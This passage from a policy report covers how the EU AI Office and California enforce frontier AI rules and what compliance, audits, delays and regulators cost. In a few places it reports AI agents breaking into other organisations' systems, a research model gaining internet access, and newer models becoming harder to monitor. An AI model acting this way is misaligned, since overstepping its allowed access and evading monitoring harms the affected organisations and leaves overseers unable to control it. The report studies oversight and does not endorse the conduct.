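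The Commission hasn't named those 30 companies, but outsiders could still test the correction rate by counting how many developers had published a summary by 24 August and counting again six months later. If hardly any new summaries have appeared, the requests achieved little.

OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient. The Commission's follow-up questions covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission received the companies' replies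 on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (KultureGeek, 2026).

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. If proceedings open, outsiders will have a firm date from which to measure the Commission's progress.

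| Measure | EU AI Office | California's bodies under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection coverage | No data; the topics of some requests are public, but not the number of duties checked | No data; the act requires no routine inspections |
| Detection rate | No data; no known re-inspection | No data; no known re-inspection |
| Time to action | About three months from the Hugging Face attack to a formal request | No known action under the act |
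| Correction rate | No data; no published findings of breach | No data; no published findings of breach |
| Repeat rate | Too early | Too early |

The three months run from 11 July, when OpenAI's agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, to the first half of October. For the first 22 days, the office had no power to demand anything. It was also in contact with both companies by 1 September, so a measure based on formal steps makes it look slower than it was. But a request for information is a very early step. If "action" means opening a formal case, the office had still not acted by early December, almost five months after 11 July.

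Whether there was a breach is disputed. The AI Act exempts some research, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this puts testing outside the office's authority. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the intrusions would not count in any measure in the table, and would be evidence of a gap in the law rather than slow enforcement.

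### Signatories and non-signatories

The Commission has promised to send fewer information requests to companies that sign its code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, according to Soares. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

Outsiders could check whether the office treats signatories and non-signatories differently by comparing the number of requests per company in each group, but most of the recipients remain unnamed. The two companies known to have received questions about the summer's incidents are both signatories, so signing doesn't protect a company after a public failure. It might still protect a company whose failures nobody has noticed, and that leniency would be more worrying. The Commission could make the comparison possible by publishing the number of requests sent to each group, without naming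 any companies.

### California's record under SB 53

Even less is known about how California enforces its own frontier AI law, SB 53. No penalty cases are publicly known, nor is the number of incident reports the state's emergency office has received. Officials decided that the law did not require the Hugging Face attack to be reported. The Midas Project filed a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and ten months later there was no public sign of a decision. The Attorney General may be investigating privately, so outsiders can't tell whether the case is moving slowly or has been dropped.

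The state moved faster under older laws. It subpoenaed OpenAI by the end of September, less than three months after the attack, and sued on 16 November, 128 days after it. Its first formal step therefore came roughly as soon as the EU's, but the state did not take it under SB 53.

The first official figures are due in 2027, when the emergency office must start publishing its anonymized yearly summary of critical safety incidents. SB 53 also requires the Attorney General to publish a similar report on employees' disclosures to his office under the act's whistleblower protections. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the act's definitions, not how developers behave.

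These reports may show how many incidents and warnings reached the state. Readers could not use them to calculate inspection coverage, because they count what people submitted, not what officials checked. The reports would not include an estimate of unreported incidents, so the detection rate would remain unknown. The act does not require them to give the dates needed to calculate the time to action, or to track whether companies fixed their faults. Readers also could not calculate the repeat rate, since incidents in successive years might involve the same company or different ones.

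Officials may have to leave out even more because there are so few large developers. If a report mentioned one incident at a company in a particular line of business, readers could probably guess which company it was. But the state could publish all five measures for all companies combined without identifying anyone. For example, it could report that it inspected 40 duties and found six breaches, that companies corrected five of them, that the median time to action was 60 days, and that one company repeated a breach.

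### Can California verify what companies tell it?

SB 53 can be criticized for lacking a systematic way to verify compliance. It requires no audit, and no agency has a duty to inspect. The Attorney General can pursue a suspected breach, but someone has to raise the suspicion first. New York City's agency similarly relied on complaints, and it missed most of the problems that a closer look revealed.

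In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53's approach, which lets legislators start by collecting evidence, with the power to check companies' claims, and write stricter rules later. They argue that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act before they understand the risks, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. The details that determine how much checking happens, such as how specific the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, are still undecided.

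That is a good argument for passing a law like SB 53 early, but it only partly answers the criticism. If nobody uses the power to verify, the evidence that legislators collect will consist largely of what companies chose to tell them, including any errors. Ziosi and colleagues concede much of this, writing that California needs stronger means of evaluation and must make sure that it hears enough about serious incidents. One member of the report's writing group has since joined the state's emergency office, and another has joined Anthropic.

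The EU faces a similar complaint despite its wider powers. An open letter described by Uuk points out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls for the capacity to check their claims about computing power and test results.

California may be able to use Illinois's yearly audits to help check compliance with SB 53. Most large developers will probably use the same framework in both states, so a breach that an Illinois auditor finds could also violate SB 53. California's Attorney General would then get leads each year without inspecting anyone, though the companies would still have chosen the auditors.

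## What compliance costs companies and regulators

More inspections would catch more breaches, but they cost money. A company's compliance costs fall into four groups: setup (writing a framework and building the records that prove compliance), operation (tests, filters, monitoring and reports), inspection, and delay. Regulators have to pay for staff, computing and outside experts.

### What the company would have spent anyway

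A careful company would do much of this work without any rule, so the cost of the rule is only the extra amount the company spends because of it. The table gives made-up figures for Halden, the invented developer with revenue of about $500 million a year.

| Cost in the first year | Total | Would have spent anyway | Extra because of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | $1.0 million | $0.6 million | $0.4 million |
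| Running | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Being checked | $0.8 million | $0 | $0.8 million |
| Delay of one week to one launch | $1.0 million | $0 | $1.0 million |
| All four | $12.8 million | $9.6 million | $3.2 million |

Halden could tell a legislature that its safety work costs 2.6 per cent of revenue, while a supporter of the law could say that the law costs Halden 0.6 per cent, and both would be telling the truth.

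The middle column is the hardest to fill in because nobody observes what a company would have done without the law. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 partly because the law would formalize what Anthropic and many other frontier developers already did. It also argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure work. If so, voluntary spending would shrink over time without the law, and the law would cost more than it first seemed to. It would also achieve more, because it would preserve work that companies would otherwise have dropped.

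### The dispute over the European figures

The best-known estimate of what AI rules cost companies comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act, and it has little to do with frontier developers. Renda and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, led the study. They listed the tasks that the proposed rules would create for a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, and estimated how long each would take and what that time would cost. The Commission put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, or about 4 per cent, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A company with no quality management system would also need to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to create one and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

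The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the study to predict that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a small or medium-sized company deploying a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. That figure is almost exactly the highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance.

The study's researchers objected that critics had misused their numbers. Their highest estimate, an overhead of 17 per cent, applied only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work, and only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications. The objection is a good one, since a medical device maker that already has a quality management system wouldn't have to buy a second. But €400,000 might be realistic for a start-up with no such system, so the figure was misleading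 mainly as a description of the typical company.

None of these figures applies to frontier developers, because the study priced modest products, before legislators added the act's rules for general-purpose models. Official American analyses don't provide the missing figures, because they mostly estimate what a law will cost the state. For example, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives detailed costs for state agencies but only a supporter's assurance that the burden on large developers is "minimal" compared with what they already do.

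The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives one figure for a frontier developer's running costs. If the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing a project needs, a training run that would have cost $100 million will cost $120 million. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and no statute specified how much it should spend. It would therefore probably have spent most of this money even without regulation, though it may also have wanted to avoid trouble with regulators.

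### What an audit might cost

Auditors and frontier developers rarely publish prices, so the best available way to estimate costs is to multiply estimated staff time by a plausible rate. California's Department of Justice expects to pay about $260,000 a year for each person who works on SB 53, including some consultants. AI auditors need rarer skills, so the estimates below assume $500,000 per person per year, including overheads.

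An audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, takes weeks or a few months. It would cost roughly $90,000 with three people working for three weeks, about the length of METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, and $625,000 with five people working for three months. A deeper AAL-2 audit would cost $2.5 million with 10 people working for six months, and $10 million with 20 people working for a year.

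| Estimated auditor's fee | Amount | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $90,000 to $625,000 | 0.02% to 0.13% | 0.0004% to 0.003% |
| AAL-2 | $2.5 million to $10 million | 0.5% to 2% | 0.01% to 0.05% |

These are rough estimates, and the team sizes are guesses. Prices in other fields suggest the estimates are the right order of magnitude. A security certification typically costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is close to the AAL-1 range, though the certification covers much less. The largest technology companies pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year, very roughly 0.01 per cent of revenue. Very large online platforms must pay for yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, but what they pay is harder to find. An AI audit could cost more per hour than a financial one, because auditors have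 no settled standard to work from and little routine work to give trainees.

The auditors' fee is only part of what a review costs a company. Homewood and colleagues note that senior managers have to negotiate the terms, employees have to sit for interviews, and lawyers may have to supervise what the reviewers see. If the company spent an hour of staff time for every hour the auditors worked, at the same rate, the figures in the table would double. The cost also rises when the evidence is scattered across many teams. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewers, involving lawyers early, and starting with a structured meeting with the reviewers.

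Existing checks can save some work too. Anthropic is already certified under ISO 27001, an information security standard, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. An auditor could reuse parts of the evidence from these checks after confirming that it covers the right systems and dates.

The table stops at AAL-2 because nobody can yet carry out a full audit at the two higher levels. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research into making those levels feasible and cost-effective. For Halden, even AAL-2 could cost several times as much as everything else the rule adds. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the fee would be a tiny fraction of revenue.

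### Delay

For a large developer, a delay can cost far more than an audit. In the earlier example, where a model adds 10 per cent to the revenue of a company with $20 billion a year, each week's delay costs about $38 million. A six-week delay would therefore cost roughly $230 million, or 1.2 per cent of annual revenue, which is 23 times the cost of the most expensive AAL-2 audit in the table.

A six-week pause is realistic. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of its research models gained limited internet access. At $38 million a week, an 11-day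 pause would cost our $20 billion company about $60 million.

For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Both companies chose to stop, so these examples show how long a delay can be but not how much delay the law causes. The August pause is a partial exception, because OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt work on a Critical model, and SB 53 makes such promises binding. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long it would have paused without that promise.

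The calculation also assumes that a pause delays the launch by the same amount of time, which may not be true. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and a company can often use idle computers for other projects or make up lost time later. A law that makes every developer wait also removes much of the risk of losing customers to a rival, so a week's delay can cost a company less under such a law than under a promise that only it keeps.

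The delay a rule causes depends a lot on its design. Illinois's yearly audit needn't hold up any launch. A rule requiring an auditor's signature before every release could hold up all of them, unless the auditor checked each test as it finished. A company could measure the delay by recording the date a model was ready except for the safety step and the date it launched. Without the first date, the company could blame the safety rules for a delay caused by unfinished software.

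### What regulators spend

California plans to spend very little on SB 53. In March 2026, the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) set out the governor's proposals, and committee staff recommended leaving them open. The table compares these proposals with New York's arrangements and a ballot initiative that would create a much stronger regulator in California.

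| Body | Yearly cost | Staff | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Department of Justice | $2.2 million in 2026–27, then $2.1 million (proposed) | 8 | Taxpayers |
| California Office of Emergency Services | $618,000 (proposed) | 2 | Taxpayers |
| New York's new AI office | Not set in the act | Not set in the act | Large developers |
| California AI Safety Commission (ballot proposal) | Probably tens of millions of dollars | 7 commissioners plus staff | Regulated companies |

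The emergency office would get slightly less for handling frontier AI incidents than the $668,000 and three posts it would get for implementing a new law on evacuating household pets. The Department of Justice's eight posts are for lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with some money for outside consultants. That team could investigate companies and take them to court, but it could not repeat a developer's safety tests without a lot of outside help.

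In the same budget, the department asked for two lawyers, a legal secretary and some consultants to work on illegal online gambling, and expected them to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, the SB 53 team of eight could manage perhaps three to five cases at once if everyone worked on litigation. Cases against frontier developers are likely to need more people. The department may have more time for enforcement than it first expected. Its original estimate of eight staff included setting up the incident reporting system and reviewing reports, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, but late amendments gave those jobs to the emergency office.

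A shortage of money could also limit the state's case against OpenAI, which relies on the Unfair Competition Law. Penalties under that law go into a fund that the Attorney General can use for consumer protection cases. According to the budget committee, the state borrowed $280 million from the fund for its general budget over two years, and the fund's projected balance falls from $216 million at the end of 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27. The state expects to repay the loans in about 2027–28.

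European institutions have more staff for technical work. The EU AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, though many of them worked on research, industrial policy or other parts of the AI Act. That year it also advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside specialists to help it assess risks such as cyber offence and loss of control. The UK government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The institute's budget pays for testing models and learning about their risks, but it can't fine anyone, so a regulator would still have to act on what it finds.

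Pay is a problem for all of these bodies. The UK institute advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 in 2025, which is high for a civil servant but low for an experienced researcher at a frontier developer. Computing costs are easier to keep down, because a regulator can ask a company for free access to its model instead of running the model itself. But the company can then see what the regulator is testing, unless they use something like the sealed system in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot.

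### Who should pay the regulator

Encode (2025), one of SB 53's sponsors, argued in August 2025 that a successful enforcement action would more than recover the cost of the measure. The bill's maximum penalty was probably still $10 million then, but legislators cut it to $1 million in September. The two agencies would spend about $8.3 million over the first three years, so if a case took three years, the state would need more than eight maximum penalties to break even. A regulator that relied on penalties would also lose its income if every company complied.

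Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Department of Financial Services divides the cost of administering the law among large developers, which can't legally operate a frontier model in the state without paying their share. The department already funds much of its work in a similar way. Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* reproduces a law under which insurers cover the department's costs of regulating insurance.

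The act calls the charges "pro rata shares" but leaves the department to calculate them. If the new office cost $4 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.0025 per cent for one earning $20 billion. Charging by revenue would spread the burden more evenly and make the largest companies the main source of the office's income.

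The ballot proposal would charge companies much more. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), they would pay registration fees and yearly assessments of up to 0.5 per cent of their Californian revenue, or in some cases an assessment based on their research spending in the state. A company with $2 billion of Californian revenue could owe $10 million a year in assessments. The commission could investigate and audit companies, certify independent evaluators, issue emergency orders and sometimes delay an increase in a model's capabilities. The Office warns that companies might change their investment plans in response, which would affect tax revenue, but is uncertain whether they would.

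Fees from developers don't create quite the same conflict of interest as an auditor's fee, because a company can't replace its regulator with a more lenient one. It can threaten to move its research elsewhere, but a state that depends on the company for taxes already faces that threat, and a fee adds only a little to it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges the largest platforms a supervisory fee of up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. The AI Act has no similar fee for model developers, so taxpayers fund the AI Office.

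### Fixed costs and small firms

Some costs hardly change with a company's size. A small developer needs a framework, a reporting procedure and someone who understands the law, just as a large one does. An audit at the top of the AAL-1 range, $625,000, would cost Halden 0.13 per cent of its revenue, but would cost a company with $10 million in revenue more than 6 per cent. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews may be too expensive for smaller AI companies for this reason.

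California's legislators responded by exempting more companies and removing the audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from July of that year, describes a new revenue threshold of $100 million, meant to avoid overburdening small start-ups, and a yearly audit that would begin only in 2030, to allow time for the small number of AI auditors to grow. By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped the audit. A frontier developer below the threshold keeps its reporting duties, but its report on each new model can be short, with facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

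Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. SB 53's supporters estimated that the developers it covers spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on their most advanced models. A start-up might raise $2 billion from investors but earn $50 million from customers. Its revenue would be too low for SB 53 to require it to publish a framework, though a $625,000 audit would cost 0.03 per cent of the money it had raised. The ballot proposal avoids this problem by also using a company's valuation, the capital it has raised and its spending.

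Revenue is also a poor guide to risk. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to SB 53's revenue threshold because a small company can build a powerful model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This is a good objection to exempting small developers entirely, but it would justify regulating more companies, which is hard to reconcile with the same groups' complaints about burden. A state could keep small developers in scope and fund a basic audit of them with fees on large developers.

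### The argument over burden

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the trade groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct a breach before facing a penalty. They saw no need to send the state quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, and wanted more flexibility in the 15-day limit for reporting incidents.

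A grace period makes sense for a missing web page, because publishing the page late fixes most of the problem. It makes less sense for a safety test, because running the test 60 days after launch doesn't protect the people who used the model before then. The other complaints are weaker. The penalty depends on severity, and developers can amend an incident report when they learn more. SB 53 also lets them propose another reasonable schedule for the summaries.

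Companies have a better case against duplicated rules. Three states will soon have similar laws with different deadlines, forms and agencies. A developer can limit the extra work by writing one framework for all three and reporting incidents by the shortest deadline. New York's office may let developers meet the state's reporting requirement by following an equivalent federal rule and sending the state a copy. California's law allows a similar arrangement.

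The fight over audits suggests that the industry sees them as the most serious burden. California dropped its audit requirement, and New York's legislature passed a similar one but removed it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Technology lobbyists also fought the Illinois law, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the law's audit requirement "a significant new obligation". On the estimates above, the fee would be small for the largest developers, so they probably have more reason to worry about what an auditor might find and publish. The fee would be a greater concern for smaller companies just above the $500 million threshold.

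### Cost per breach

Whether a check is worth its price depends on what it finds or prevents. Suppose a basic audit costs $0.5 million and finds two of a company's ten breaches, while a deeper one costs $5 million and finds eight. The average cost per breach found is $250,000 for the basic audit and $625,000 for the deeper one. But a regulator choosing between them needs the cost of each additional breach:

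($5 million − $0.5 million) ÷ (8 − 2) = $750,000

The deeper audit is worthwhile if finding and fixing each of those six breaches avoids more than $750,000 of expected harm. Suppose an unfixed breach adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an incident that causes $1 billion of damage. Fixing it is worth $1 million, so the deeper audit is worthwhile. If the added chance is 1 in 10,000, fixing the breach is worth only $100,000 and the deeper audit costs too much. Nobody knows these probabilities well, so a regulator should publish the range of values under which its choice makes sense. It should also separate serious breaches from trivial ones, because an auditor can report a very low cost per breach by finding many trivial ones, such as missing signatures.

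Cost per breach found also undervalues deterrence. If companies behave better because they expect a thorough audit, the auditor finds fewer breaches and appears to be worse value. Cost per breach prevented avoids this problem. If 20 companies would have committed 40 breaches without audits but commit 25 with them, the audits have prevented 15. At $0.8 million per company, the audits cost $16 million, or about $1.1 million for each breach prevented.

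Estimating how many breaches would occur without audits requires a comparison group, like the one in the Gujarat experiment. Illinois can't easily create one, because its law will require an audit from every large developer and there are only a few of them. It could instead vary the depth of the checks. Each year, a regulator could randomly choose half of the duties in each company's framework for close inspection and tell the company which ones. The following year, a separate team could check a sample of all the duties with equal care. If companies broke the closely inspected duties less often, the difference would give a rough estimate of how many breaches the extra inspection prevented, though the estimate would be too low if companies became more careful about everything.
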